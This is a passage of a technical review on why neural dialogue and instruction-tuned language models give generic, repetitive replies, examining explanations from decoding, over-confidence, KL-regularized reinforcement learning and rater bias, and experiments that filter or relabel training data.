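Jiang and colleagues' ordinary model began 74% of its replies with "I", compared with 14% of human replies, but it used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next word. If "I" is the most probable opening for 74% of the messages, it will open 74% of the replies, even if its probability is only 14% each time. To tell whether the model overestimates the probability of "I", we would need to compare the human 14% with the average probability that the model assigned to "I" as an opening, which the paper does not give.

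A year earlier, two members of the same team had proposed a related cause. Jiang and de Rijke (2018) suggested in *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence Models So Dull?* that the models are over-confident, meaning that they concentrate too much probability on a few words. They described a snowball effect in which the decoder's state depends less on the message with every word it takes in. If the probabilities at one step are too concentrated, the word chosen there feeds into the next step, and the distortion builds up. Li and colleagues had also noticed the message's declining influence, and that the first words largely determine the rest of a reply.

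The evidence was a plot of the ten highest word probabilities at each step, for a single message about recognising the brilliance in everyone. It covered two models, one with attention, which gives the decoder direct access to each word of the message, and one without. In both, the highest probability tended to grow from step to step. By the end, the model without attention was repeating itself, and the model with attention had produced the irrelevant word "overlapping".

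Growing confidence does not by itself show over-confidence, because later words in a sentence are usually easier to predict. After "I don't", for example, the word "know" is very probable in human conversation too. Showing over-confidence would require comparing the model's probabilities with how often people use each word in the same place, which takes more than one message.

Jiang and de Rijke wrote that nobody had yet published a test of whether correcting over-confidence helps. Jiang and colleagues ran one the following year. They refined a trained model with a confidence penalty, an extra term in the loss that rewards more evenly spread probabilities, and compared it with a model refined the same way without the penalty. Distinct-1 rose modestly, from 0.036 to 0.042 on film subtitles and from 0.057 to 0.060 on Twitter. These gains don't show that the original model was over-confident,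 because the penalty would spread out the probabilities of an accurate model too.

### Comparing "I don't know" with the human reply

Khayrallah and Sedoc (2020), in *Measuring the 'I don't know' Problem through the Lens of Gricean Quantity*, trained dialogue models on about 80,000 turns of everyday conversation written for English learners. For each message, they compared the average score per word of "I don't know" with that of the human reply. With standard settings, "I don't know" scored higher on 71.5% of the messages in the training data. They then tried many combinations of vocabulary size, learning rate and other training settings, and the best one brought the figure below 5%.

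The 71.5% is weaker evidence of a fundamental problem in the model than Khayrallah and Sedoc suggest when they say that a model should "know" the replies in its own training data. In the 2% example, a perfect model ranks "I don't know" above the human reply in 98% of cases, because 98% of the human replies are specific ones, each a tenth as probable as "I don't know". A model that nearly always ranks the human reply higher on its training messages has probably memorised many of them.

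The tuned model ranked the human reply above "I don't know" for 95.3% of the training messages but only 35.7% of the test messages, up from 12.2% before tuning. Tuning therefore removed some of the preference for "I don't know" on new messages but left most of it in place. It also made little difference to readers' ratings. Crowdworkers rated the replies to 100 messages on a five-point scale, and the average for interestingness rose from 2.6 to 2.7, compared with 4.0 for the human replies. Coherence rose from 3.5 to 3.8.

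Errors in training don't always favour common replies, either. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure sameness as the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If people answer "yes" and "no" equally often, this chance is $0.5^2+0.5^2=0.5$. For a model that says "yes" 60% or 40% of the time, it is 0.52, so random errors in either direction increase sameness. But a systematic error can reduce it. If 90% of people say "yes", the chance is 0.82 for people but 0.58 for a model that says "yes" only 70% of the time.

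Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the model's chance and the human one cannot exceed the square root of the model's excess loss. Excess loss is how far the model's average loss on new data is above the lowest achievable value. An excess of 0.01, for example, allows a gap of at most 0.1. Better maximum likelihood training must therefore eventually close the gap.

They checked this by further training four small instruction-following models, from Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen families, on people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the four started with a median chance of coincidence 1.6 to 2.9 times the human one, and with enough survey data all four came close to the human level. On solutions to programming problems, the models started at 0.74 to 1.64 times the human level and moved towards it. These models are very different from the recurrent networks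 of 2015, but the proof still makes it hard to argue that maximum likelihood training is inherently biased towards sameness. The proof concerns sampled answers, so a search for the most probable one could still return the same stock reply every time.

### Choosing the words and putting them in order

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Neural Response Generation Models Prefer Universal Replies?*, tried to derive the problem mathematically. They split the probability of a reply $y$ to a message $x$ into two factors:

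$$p(y\mid x)=p(S(y)\mid x)\;\,p(y\mid S(y),x)$$

$S(y)$ is the set of words in the reply, ignoring their order. For "I'm cooking dinner", the first factor is the probability that the reply consists of "I'm", "cooking" and "dinner", and the second is the probability of that order given those words. This split is exact because a reply determines its set of words. The split is only a way to analyse the probability, and the model still produces its reply one word at a time.

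**Choosing the words.** Wu and colleagues treat the words of a reply as independent and argue that, for a message with $K$ different human replies, the best strategy is to give each word a probability that matches its frequency across those replies. In their example, the forum post "I would add Metropolis to the list" has six replies. One praises the film's background art, one praises its director, and another asks whether it is based on a book. "Film" and "I" appear more than once, while "director" and "background" each appear once, so the model learns to prefer the common words. Wu and colleagues also derive an upper limit for the word-choice factor that shrinks as $K$ grows, so messages with many different replies are the hardest to learn. They put $K$ at about 1 for translation.

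This is essentially the 2% argument applied to words instead of whole replies, and it doesn't require a training error either. Wu and colleagues' data fit it only loosely. They collected message-reply pairs from Douban, a Chinese social network, and 70% of the training messages had a single reply. For those messages $K$ is 1, as in translation, so the argument works only if the model treats many similar messages as one.

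**Putting them in order.** Wu and colleagues claim that the second factor hardly depends on the message. Bayes' theorem turns it into

$$p(y\mid S(y),x)=p(y\mid S(y))\;\frac{p(x\mid y)}{p(x\mid S(y))}.$$

The first term on the right has no message in it, so everything depends on the fraction. Its denominator is an average over all replies that one could build from the same words: the true reply, universal replies and other specific replies. Wu and colleagues use these lemmas to simplify it:

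- A universal reply follows a huge number of messages, $M$, so the probability that it goes with this particular message, $1/M$, is negligible.
- Universal replies take up nearly all of the probability given the set of words, which leaves almost none for the other specific replies.
- Each specific reply follows exactly $K$ different messages, so $p(x\mid y)=1/K$.

The fraction then simplifies, and the whole factor becomes proportional to

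$$\frac{p(y\mid S(y))}{p(y\mid S(y))+K\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ stands for the negligible terms. The message no longer appears. Wu and colleagues conclude that training on word order mostly teaches a model which orders are grammatical.

The lemma that universal replies take up nearly all the probability relies on Zipf's law, an empirical rule that a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank. Wu and colleagues give the word of rank $i$ a probability of $0.1/i$, so the 1,000 most common words make up about 75% of all text. These figures are approximate, since the probabilities would add up to about 1.09 over their vocabulary of nearly 30,000 words, but this does little harm. The definition of a universal reply is a bigger problem. They start from replies that contain only common words and assume that all of these follow a huge number of messages. "I'm cooking dinner"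 could easily contain only common words without following a huge number of messages.

The lemma that a specific reply follows exactly $K$ messages is weaker still, because a line can have many more possible replies than messages it could answer. "It's ten past four" answers one question, asked in a few wordings, but many different lines could come after it. Wu and colleagues argue that a line with $K$ replies must also have $K$ messages, since each line in a long conversation is both a reply to the line before and a message for the line after, but this dual role doesn't make the two numbers equal. The averages in their data are close, with at least 1.36 replies per message and about 1.33 messages per reply, but averages are weak evidence about any single reply.

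The lemmas also conflict. The true reply is a specific reply, so by the lemma on universal replies its probability given the set of words must be tiny. Wu and colleagues drop other terms as negligible next to this probability, but it is then about as small as those terms, so dropping them is no longer justified.

Most importantly, setting $p(x\mid y)$ to $1/K$ removes the message from the formula by assumption. It treats all fitting replies equally and leaves out the replies that don't fit, for which $p(x\mid y)$ is close to zero. The message is needed to tell the two apart. For example, the best order of the words "the", "man", "bit" and "dog" depends on whether the message was "Why is the man limping?" or "Why is the dog limping?" For short replies whose words fit together in only one way, there is little left for the message to determine, so the claim is probably close to the truth.

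Wu and colleagues also infer from their results that generic replies come from learning rather than search. Rescoring an ordinary model's candidates by mutual information raised the share of replies that annotators found both relevant and informative from 27.0% to 28.2%. Changing the training loss instead raised it to 36.4%. But rescoring can only pick from the candidates it receives. Wu and colleagues used a beam size of 10, against 200 for Li and colleagues, so a good reply may often have been missing from the list.

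### Rewards in post-training

The explanations so far concern models that learn to imitate people. In the reinforcement learning stage of post-training, the target is a high reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. In the notation of GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, training looks for the probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

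$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's replies. The second is the penalty. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new probabilities have moved from it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues ask what the model would look like if training solved this problem perfectly. The solution, which earlier papers had already derived, is

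$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model has ten equally likely replies to a message, and raters give one of them a reward 1 higher than the others. With $\beta=0.25$, that reply's weight grows by a factor of $e^{4}$, or about 55. Its probability becomes $55/(55+9)$, about 86%, and the other nine get about 1.6% each. With $\beta=1$ the favoured reply would get only 23%, and with $\beta=0.1$ more than 99.9%. Because a reply's weight grows exponentially with its reward, a small difference in reward can give one reply almost all the probability. GX-Chen and colleagues cite 0.001 as a commonly used value of $\beta$. At that value, a reward only 0.1 higher makes one reply more than $10^{43}$ times as probable as another that was equally likely at the start.

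When rewards are equal, however, training preserves the starting model's preferences. In mathematics training, a correct answer typically earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the exponential factor is the same for all correct answers. If the starting model uses one correct method fifteen times as often as another, the optimum does too, whatever the value of $\beta$, so the mix of correct methods becomes neither more nor less varied.

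When both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, $\beta$ determines which reply ends up most probable. In one simulation, a familiar answer had a reward of 0.75 and a less familiar one had a reward of 1.0, with starting log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95. The two end up equally probable when $\beta$ is $0.25/1.9$, or about 0.13. The familiar answer is more probable when $\beta$ is above that value, and the higher-reward one is more probable when it is below.

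Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, go further and argue that collapse onto a few outcomes is inevitable. They study a model that picks one of a few outcomes and is trained only to raise its average reward. In their equations, an outcome's score changes at a rate equal to its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the current average. Suppose A and B are both good (reward 1) and C is bad (reward 0), with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so A and B each have an advantage of 0.2. A's score rises at a rate of 0.10 and B's at 0.06, so A's lead over B grows although both have the same reward.

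They say that this happens even when rewards are equal, but it also requires some worse outcome such as C. If every outcome has the same reward, every advantage is zero and the probabilities don't change. The drift also slows as C becomes rare. They claim that a KL penalty merely opposes the collapse, but their equation contains no penalty. With one, GX-Chen and colleagues' solution applies, and A and B return to their starting ratio at the optimum. How much the drift matters in practice therefore depends on the strength of the penalty and how close training gets to the optimum. In a simulation with four equally good regions on a grid, Sinha and colleagues found that a standard training method put most of the probability on one region, even with a bonus for varied choices.

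### Raters who prefer typical answers

Both analyses take the rewards as given. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human ratings favour sameness from the start. Psychologists have long found that people like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters do too, they will give a typical answer a higher rating than an unusual one of the same quality. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias and write the reward as

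$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\,\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y),$$

where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real quality of the answer and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. An answer counts as typical if the starting model gives it a high probability. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta},\qquad \gamma=1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

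Among equally good answers, the second factor is constant, and the model raises its starting probabilities to the power $\gamma$, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature.

To estimate $\alpha$, they used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and measured how probable each answer was under two large models without post-training. The more probable answers tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The estimates of $\alpha$ were 0.57 ± 0.07 with one model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with the other.

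Suppose that a user asks for a joke, that the starting model returns one stock joke 2% of the time and each of 490 others 0.2% of the time, and that all the jokes are equally funny. With $\alpha=0.57$ and $\beta=0.25$, $\gamma$ is about 3.3. After post-training, the stock joke goes from ten times as probable as any other joke to about 1,900 times as probable, and its share of samples rises from 2% to about 80%.

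The 80% is only an illustration, because Zhang and colleagues estimated $\alpha$ from the average log-probability per word, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, and because a suitable $\beta$ depends on the scale of the rewards. The estimate of $\alpha$ may also overstate the bias. Two answers with the same correctness rating can differ in clarity or completeness, so raters may prefer the more probable answer because it is clearer or more complete, not just because it is familiar.

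### Where the predictions differ

| Explanation | Does sampling remove the sameness? | Does more accurate training remove it? | Where should it be worst? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the most probable reply | Yes, generic replies come up as often as in the data | No | Messages with many possible replies |
| Loss imbalance and over-confidence | Only in part, because the probabilities themselves are wrong | Yes | The first word under loss imbalance, later words under the snowball effect |
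| Word choice and word order | Yes, if the model has learned the word frequencies correctly | No | Messages with many replies, with a word order that ignores the message |
| Reward maximisation | No, if $\beta$ is small or raters favour typical answers | No, because the optimum itself is concentrated | Requests with many good answers, after post-training |

For the early dialogue models, the evidence from sampling favours the first explanation. Serban and colleagues' film-script model gave mostly generic replies under beam search but not when its replies were sampled. The low total probability of "I don't know" in Li and colleagues' list is consistent with this explanation. Some over-prediction is still possible, because neither result involves comparing the model's probabilities with how often people give the same replies to the same messages.

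Reward maximisation also leads to a different kind of sameness. Raters are likely to mark down "I don't know" as an answer to a question the model could have answered. With $\beta=0.25$, if that reply earns a reward 1 lower than the alternatives, it becomes about 55 times less probable relative to them. Post-training could in this way remove the generic reply that fits every message while making the answers to any one message more alike. This is consistent with the recent counts, in which chat models gave very similar answers to the same request and dissimilar answers to different requests.

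Tests with random choices show that sampling can add little variety after post-training. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), more than 94% of calls returned the same option on prompts where every option should have been equally likely. The gap in the model's internal scores sometimes exceeded 14, or odds of more than a million to one. Sampling divides this gap by the temperature, so reducing the odds to ten to one would take a temperature of about 6, well above the provider's limit. The paper attributes the lack of variety to instruction tuning, which can include imitation of example answers, so rewards may not be the only cause.

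## Experiments that change the training data

The explanations in the previous section attribute different shares of the problem to the training data and to errors in learning it. One way to separate the two is to train the same model on altered data and see how its replies change.

### Shuffling a translation corpus

In 2017, the same sequence-to-sequence design worked well for translation but poorly for dialogue. In *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017) suspected that the training data caused this, because a sentence has only a few good translations while a message can have many good replies. They tested this by making translation data more like dialogue data.

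The researchers took 5.8 million pairs of English and German sentences and shuffled the German sentences in 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the pairs, so that each English sentence in those pairs was matched with a random German one. They trained the same model with the same settings on each version. For comparison, they also trained it on 221,000 message-reply pairs from film scripts.

| Output | Words per sentence | Word rarity | Entropy | BLEU |
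|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human replies in film scripts | 14.4 | 8.79 | 8.91 | |
| Dialogue model | 11.7 | 8.08 | 7.92 | 1.84 |
| Human translations | 21.5 | 11.4 | 10.2 | |
| Translation model, no shuffling | 21.2 | 11.1 | 9.98 | 27.2 |
| 25% shuffled | 21.0 | 10.9 | 9.81 | 24.4 |
| 50% shuffled | 20.7 | 10.8 | 9.66 | 21.1 |
| 75% shuffled | 19.9 | 10.6 | 9.39 | 17.2 |
| 100% shuffled | 15.9 | 9.34 | 4.46 | 0.024 |

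Mou and colleagues scored Chinese forum replies by word rarity, with rarer words scoring higher. Entropy measures how widely the output spreads over the vocabulary, so it is low when a model keeps using the same few words.

Full shuffling shortened the output from 21.2 to 15.9 words and cut its entropy from 9.98 to 4.46. If these figures are in bits, as their size suggests, the drop is equivalent to going from about 1,000 equally common words to about 22. A single 16-word sentence repeated for every input would have an entropy of at most 4 bits, so the model probably produced nearly the same translation for every input.

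Another result from Wei and colleagues fits this reading. They measured how well the decoder's state predicts its position in the sentence. The share of variation explained was 0.87 without shuffling, between 0.62 and 0.72 with partial shuffling, and 0.85 with full shuffling. They had no good explanation for the rise under full shuffling. But if a model writes almost the same sentence every time, its state at the fifth word, for example, is also almost the same every time, which makes the position easy to predict.

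Full shuffling is a much harsher condition than ordinary conversation. "What are you doing?" has many good replies, but most sentences would not be among them. A fully shuffled English sentence carries no information about its German partner, so the model can learn only which German sentences are common.

Partial shuffling had small effects. With 75% of the pairs shuffled, the output was 6% shorter than without shuffling, and its entropy fell by 0.59, about a tenth of the drop under full shuffling. One likely reason is that the random partners are all different, so no single wrong sentence occurs often enough to outweigh the correct translation, which remains in a quarter of the pairs. Dialogue data also contains scattered specific replies, but it has a few stock phrases that follow almost anything, and shuffling a translation corpus does not create these.

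Still, the dialogue model was not far behind people on these measures either. It fell short of human replies by 0.7 in word rarity and 1.0 in entropy. The translation model trained on 75% shuffled data fell short of human translations by 0.8 on both. The two tasks are hard to compare, however, because the translation model learned from 26 times as many pairs. Wei and colleagues conclude only that having many plausible replies could be one cause.

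### Deleting the replies a model gives most often

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017), in *Data Distillation for Controlling Specificity in Dialogue Generation*, tested frequent phrases more directly. Li was also the first author of the 2016 paper on generic replies. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a sequence-to-sequence model on pairs of subtitle lines.
2. Generate a million replies with greedy decoding, and list every reply that occurs more than 100 times.
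3. Use the model's encoder to compare each human reply in the training data with the listed ones, and delete the 8–10% of pairs whose replies come closest to the list.
4. Train a new model from scratch on what is left, and start again.

They explain the expected result with an example about fruit. If 30% of people pick an apple, 25% an orange and 15% each of three kinds of berry, a model that returns the most probable fruit always returns an apple. Deleting the apples from the data makes it always return an orange.

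The subtitle models behaved much like this over the first four rounds:

| Round | Training pairs (millions) | Most common reply | Share of all replies | Distinct-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.2 | I don't know what you are talking about. | 14.6% | 0.0065 |
| 2 | 40.6 | I'm not in the mood. | 5.4% | 0.0092 |
| 3 | 35.7 | I'm not an idiot. | 4.1% | 0.0118 |
| 4 | 32.7 | I'm not from around here. | 3.0% | 0.0144 |

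After the first deletion, "I don't know what you are talking about" was no longer among the 15 most common replies. The 15 most common replies made up 43% of the output in round 1, 25% in round 2 and 19% in round 3. By round 8, when about half the data had been deleted, distinct-1 had reached 0.031.

This is good evidence that the first model's stock replies came from similar lines in its training data. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky did not train a comparison model on data with a random tenth removed, but random removal would hardly reduce a phrase from 14.6% of replies to almost none.

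The experiment also shows that deleting a favourite reply mostly results in a new favourite. Some of the new favourites were not vague. The second model answered "I'm gonna take a look at the New York Times" to about 21,000 of the million messages. New favourites are to be expected if the cause is the search for the most probable reply, since some reply must be the most probable after every deletion.

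Crowdworkers ranked replies to 200 messages, and they placed the second model, trained after the first deletion, above the first model 62% of the time. Later models gave more concrete but riskier replies. Asked whether they had any idea what caused the explosion, the first model answered "I have no idea" and the seventh answered that it was a meteor. The models also became worse at predicting human replies in the original data. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between at each step, rose from 33.2 to 37.2 over the eight rounds.

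Li, Monroe and Jurafsky did not want to remove generic replies completely, because people also say "I don't know what you are talking about" when they don't understand a message. They trained another model to choose which of the eight models should answer each message. It chose the first, most generic model for 16% of messages, often ones that contained unknown words. Crowdworkers ranked the replies it selected above the first model's replies 64% of the time and below them 28% of the time, with 8% ties.

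Training data can also be filtered by the length or specificity of replies. *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*, another paper by Li and colleagues from 2017, removed short replies. *Domain Agnostic Real-Valued Specificity Prediction* (2018) compared this with removing the same number of replies that a classifier rated least specific. Each method discarded about half of 14 million question-and-answer pairs from subtitles. Removing unspecific replies gave a distinct-1 of 0.0199, against 0.0177 for removing short ones. Crowdworkers judged replies from the model trained without unspecific replies more informative in 38.9% of comparisons and less informative in 29.0%. The comparison included no model trained on the full data, so it shows which filter works better but not how much either one helps.

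### Filtering by entropy

Csaky, Purgai and Recski (2019), in *Improving Neural Conversational Models with Entropy-Based Data Filtering*, looked for generic lines in the data itself, without training a model first. For each message $s$, they calculated the entropy of the replies $t_i$ that follow it:

$$H(s)=-\sum_i p(t_i\mid s)\,\log_2 p(t_i\mid s)$$

If "What did you do today?" occurs four times in the data with four different replies, each reply has a probability of 1/4 and the entropy is 2 bits. If "What colour is the sky?" also occurs four times, with "Blue" three times and "Grey" once, the entropy is 0.81 bits. A message that occurs only once has an entropy of zero.

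The same formula gives the entropy of a reply, computed over the messages it follows. If "I don't know" follows eight different messages once each, its entropy is 3 bits. High entropy therefore indicates a message that many replies can follow or a reply that can follow many messages.

Csaky and colleagues applied this mainly to DailyDialog, the collection of conversations for English learners that Khayrallah and Sedoc also used. The message with the highest entropy was "yes.", which occurs 173 times and has an entropy of 7.06 bits, the same as a message with about 133 equally common replies. "Thank you" and "why?" came next.

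They tried three versions of the filter, each with a limit of 1 bit. Deleting pairs whose message was over the limit removed 5.6% of the data, deleting pairs whose reply was over it removed 7.0%, and deleting pairs where either was over it removed 12.2%.

The method misses generic lines that occur only once. A line such as "Well, I really don't know about that" then has zero entropy and counts as perfectly specific. About 87% of the lines in DailyDialog had zero entropy, nearly always for this reason. To catch such cases, Csaky and colleagues also grouped similar lines and calculated the entropy of each group, but this worked less well than exact matching, probably because some lines were grouped wrongly. One group had more than 5,000 lines with no common meaning, so they left it out of the filtering.

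Filtering out high-entropy replies worked best. The model trained on the remaining data beat the one trained on unfiltered data on 16 of 17 automatic scores. This count overstates the improvement because several of the scores are related. Four are versions of BLEU, one is the length of the replies, and two more are multiplied by length, which grew from an average of 8.6 to 10.9 words.

Only distinct-1 got worse, falling from 0.0290 to 0.0266, while distinct-2 stayed almost the same (0.149 and 0.150). Distinct-1 falls as the number of words grows, so longer replies alone lower it. Multiplying distinct-1 by length roughly corrects for this and suggests that the filtered model used about 16% more different words over the whole test set.

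Training for longer raised the distinct scores far more than filtering did. After 150 passes through the data, well beyond the point where the loss on unseen conversations was lowest, the unfiltered model had a distinct-1 of 0.0465 and a distinct-2 of 0.297, compared with 0.0488 and 0.362 for human replies. By then, every filtered model had lower distinct scores than the unfiltered one. Csaky and colleagues point out that some messages occur in both the training and the test data, which would reward memorising.

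The results on noisier data were mixed. On film scripts, filtering both sides raised distinct-1 from 0.0005 to 0.0021, though human replies scored 0.040. On Twitter, filtering both sides lowered it from 0.0021 to 0.0012. The other scores were not much help on Twitter, because human replies drawn at random from the training data beat every model on three of the four BLEU scores, although they were unrelated to the messages. Csaky and colleagues left human ratings for later work.

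An independent test two years later was less favourable. *Identifying Untrustworthy Samples* (2021) applied the entropy filter to both sides of the data for four types of model. On DailyDialog, Distinct-1 fell for all four, for example from 0.0169 to 0.0120 for a sequence-to-sequence model. On subtitles, it fell for three and rose for one. Longer replies may again explain part of the drop, but these results give little evidence that the filter cures repetition.

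The same paper proposed another filter, which removes as many pairs as the entropy filter but scores them on seven qualities, including specificity, relevance and grammar. Three annotators compared replies from models trained with and without this filter. Depending on the model and dataset, they preferred the filtered model's reply for 43–56% of messages and the unfiltered model's for 7–15%. So deleting a modest share of the data can improve a model noticeably, but this filter targets bad pairs in general, not frequent phrases in particular.

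In subtitles, mismatched pairs may be a bigger problem than generic ones. In *Filtering Noisy Dialogue Corpora by Connectivity and Content Relatedness* (Akama, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020), crowdworkers judged whether pairs of neighbouring subtitle lines were acceptable as a dialogue. Only about half were, and more than a quarter were clearly unacceptable. The entropy scores had almost no correlation with these judgments (−0.12 for messages and 0.05 for replies, over 200 pairs). The entropy filter is meant to find dull lines, and these results mean that it leaves the mismatched ones in place. As the previous section explained, mismatched lines could also push "I don't know" to the top of the list.

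### Testing "I don't know" on filtered data

Khayrallah and Sedoc asked whether such methods reduce generic replies in particular or just improve models in general. Their test, Relative Utterance Quantity, checks whether a model scores "I don't know" above the human reply. It is named after the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, the principle that speakers should be informative. Someone who answers "I don't know" to "What colour is grass?" breaks this maxim. Unlike BLEU, the test works on the training data and needs no test set.

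They ran it on the two models from the previous section, which were trained on the full DailyDialog data with standard and tuned settings. They also ran it on two models trained on a version without the high-entropy replies. The last three columns give crowdworkers' average ratings out of five.

| Model | "I don't know" beats the human reply (training messages) | The same (test messages) | Fluency | Coherence | Interestingness |
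|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full data, standard settings | 71.5% | 87.8% | 4.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Full data, tuned | 4.7% | 64.3% | 4.8 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Filtered data, standard settings | 62.1% | 84.5% | 4.4 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Filtered data, tuned | 10.8% | 69.3% | 4.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Human replies | | | 4.9 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

Filtering lowered the figure for training messages from 71.5% to 62.1%, a much smaller drop than tuning produced. The 62.1% is surprisingly high, because the filter must have removed almost every pair in which "I don't know" was the whole reply. Even a reply that follows only three different messages, once each, has an entropy of 1.58 bits, which is over the limit of 1.

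The model could still have learned the phrase from longer replies such as "I don't know what to do". Each word of the phrase is easy to predict from the one before, so the phrase gets a high average score even if people never say it on its own. Deleting exact copies of a frequent phrase is therefore not enough to stop a model from scoring it highly. The filter of Li, Monroe and Jurafsky, which also deleted replies with similar meanings, had a much clearer effect on the model's replies, though they measured something different.

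The tuned settings help explain the drop to 4.7%. The standard settings used a dropout of 0.4, so training randomly switched off 40% of the signals in the network at each step, which makes it harder to memorise examples. The tuned settings used no dropout, which supports the earlier suspicion that the tuned model did well on its training messages largely by remembering them. Csaky and colleagues' unfiltered model also gave more varied replies when they trained it long past the usual stopping point.

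With tuned settings, filtering raised the interestingness rating from 2.7 to 3.3, the largest gain in the experiment, but lowered coherence from 3.8 to 3.1 and fluency from 4.8 to 4.4. With standard settings, the ratings moved in the same directions, but interestingness rose by only 0.2.

In direct comparisons on 480 messages, crowdworkers slightly preferred the models trained on the full data, by 42.4% to 38.5% with tuned settings and 41.6% to 37.0% with standard ones. They had no preference between tuned and untuned versions of the full-data model (36.5% and 36.3%). Filtering did not improve distinct-1 under standard settings here either (0.023 against 0.024).

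Khayrallah and Sedoc conclude that the problem should be fixed in the data or the model before decoding. Their results make this look difficult, because a large change in the test score barely changed which replies people preferred.

### Fine-tuning data in current models

Researchers can change the example answers used in post-training, much as others changed the dialogue data. Two studies from 2026 seem at first to disagree about the effect.

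Skobelev and colleagues, whose work the previous section described, found that more fine-tuning data brings the variety of a model's answers closer to the variety of people's answers, whether the model's variety starts out too low or too high. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 survey answers, the typical chance that two of a model's answers match was within 10% of the human chance for all four models on all three surveys. The two chances stayed close when they compared the models with people whose answers they had kept out of the training data.

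However, fine-tuning on a little data can make answers less varied. The smaller of the two Qwen models started out almost exactly as varied as people on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. After fine-tuning on few examples, its answers matched each other 2.22 times as often as people's did, and they returned to the human level only with more data. This fits the argument that random errors tend to increase sameness.

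To see where such errors come from, Skobelev and colleagues trained small models on two artificial languages for which they knew the true probability of every next word. They trained 100 models at each of 100 data sizes for each language, 20,000 in all. In the first language, the models started from random settings, which spread probability evenly over the words. Their output was too varied with the least data and too repetitive at most larger sizes. In the second, the models already favoured a few common words before training, and their output was too repetitive from the start. Whether a model's output is too varied or too repetitive thus depends on the starting model as well as on the amount of data.

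Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, found that more data had the opposite effect. They fine-tuned models on example answers to users' requests and then had them write stories. The more examples a model saw, and the better it fitted them, the less varied its stories became.

The two results are compatible if fine-tuning brings the variety of a model's output closer to that of its training examples. Survey answers come from thousands of people who disagree with one another. Collections of example answers may cover a much narrower range of subjects and styles, and a model that fits them closely produces a similarly narrow range.

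Springer and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned models on subsets of a synthetic collection in which every story has a labelled topic. Each subset had about 200,000 stories spread evenly over 5, 14 or 48 topics, so only the variety changed. An automatic judge labelled the topics of the stories that the models wrote. Models trained on more varied topics wrote about more varied topics, and the same pattern appeared when the experiment varied the personas instead.

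This design avoids a weakness of the dialogue filters. Deleting generic replies also shrinks the corpus, lengthens the average reply and changes the mix of subjects, and any of these could affect the result. None of the dialogue experiments trained models on corpora of equal size that differed only in how often "I don't know" occurs, so they cannot show how rare a stock phrase must become before a model stops producing it, or how much a model would still repeat itself if its training data had no stock phrases. The story experiment suggests that a model's variety comes from its data, but it concerns different stories written for one request, while the problem in dialogue is the same reply given to many messages.

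The main proposal by Springer and colleagues changes the format of the data instead of its variety. It treats a reply $y$ to a message $x$ as the result of a choice of content $z$ followed by the wording:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\;p(y\mid x,z)$$

Fine-tuning on example answers changes both factors, but often only the second needs to change. For example, a developer may want a model to write better stories without making every story about a girl in a cottage.

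They therefore put short labels, such as the topic, the location and the people in the text, before each passage of the general text used in the first training stage. In fine-tuning, they labelled the example answers in the same way but left the labels out of the loss, so the model was trained to write answers that fit given labels but not directly trained to choose the labels. Given a request, the finished model writes its own labels first and then the answer. One such model, asked for a story, wrote "LOCATION:Baghdad" and continued from that label.

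The researchers measured variety by having an automatic judge classify each story on eight attributes, such as genre and the main character's name, and averaging the entropy of the classifications. For their largest model, with 2.5 billion parameters, the score was 8.56 before fine-tuning and 6.88 after ordinary fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with labels gave a score of 8.30, which recovered about 85% of the loss. Average accuracy on reasoning and knowledge tests was almost the same with labels (62.3%) as without (62.4%).

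Both parts of the method mattered. When the labelled model answered without first producing labels, its score dropped to 7.01. Adding labels only in fine-tuning also gave much less variety than the full method. Developers have to label the enormous text collections used in the first stage of training, so they cannot apply the full method to a model they have already trained.

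## Comparisons of one model before and after post-training

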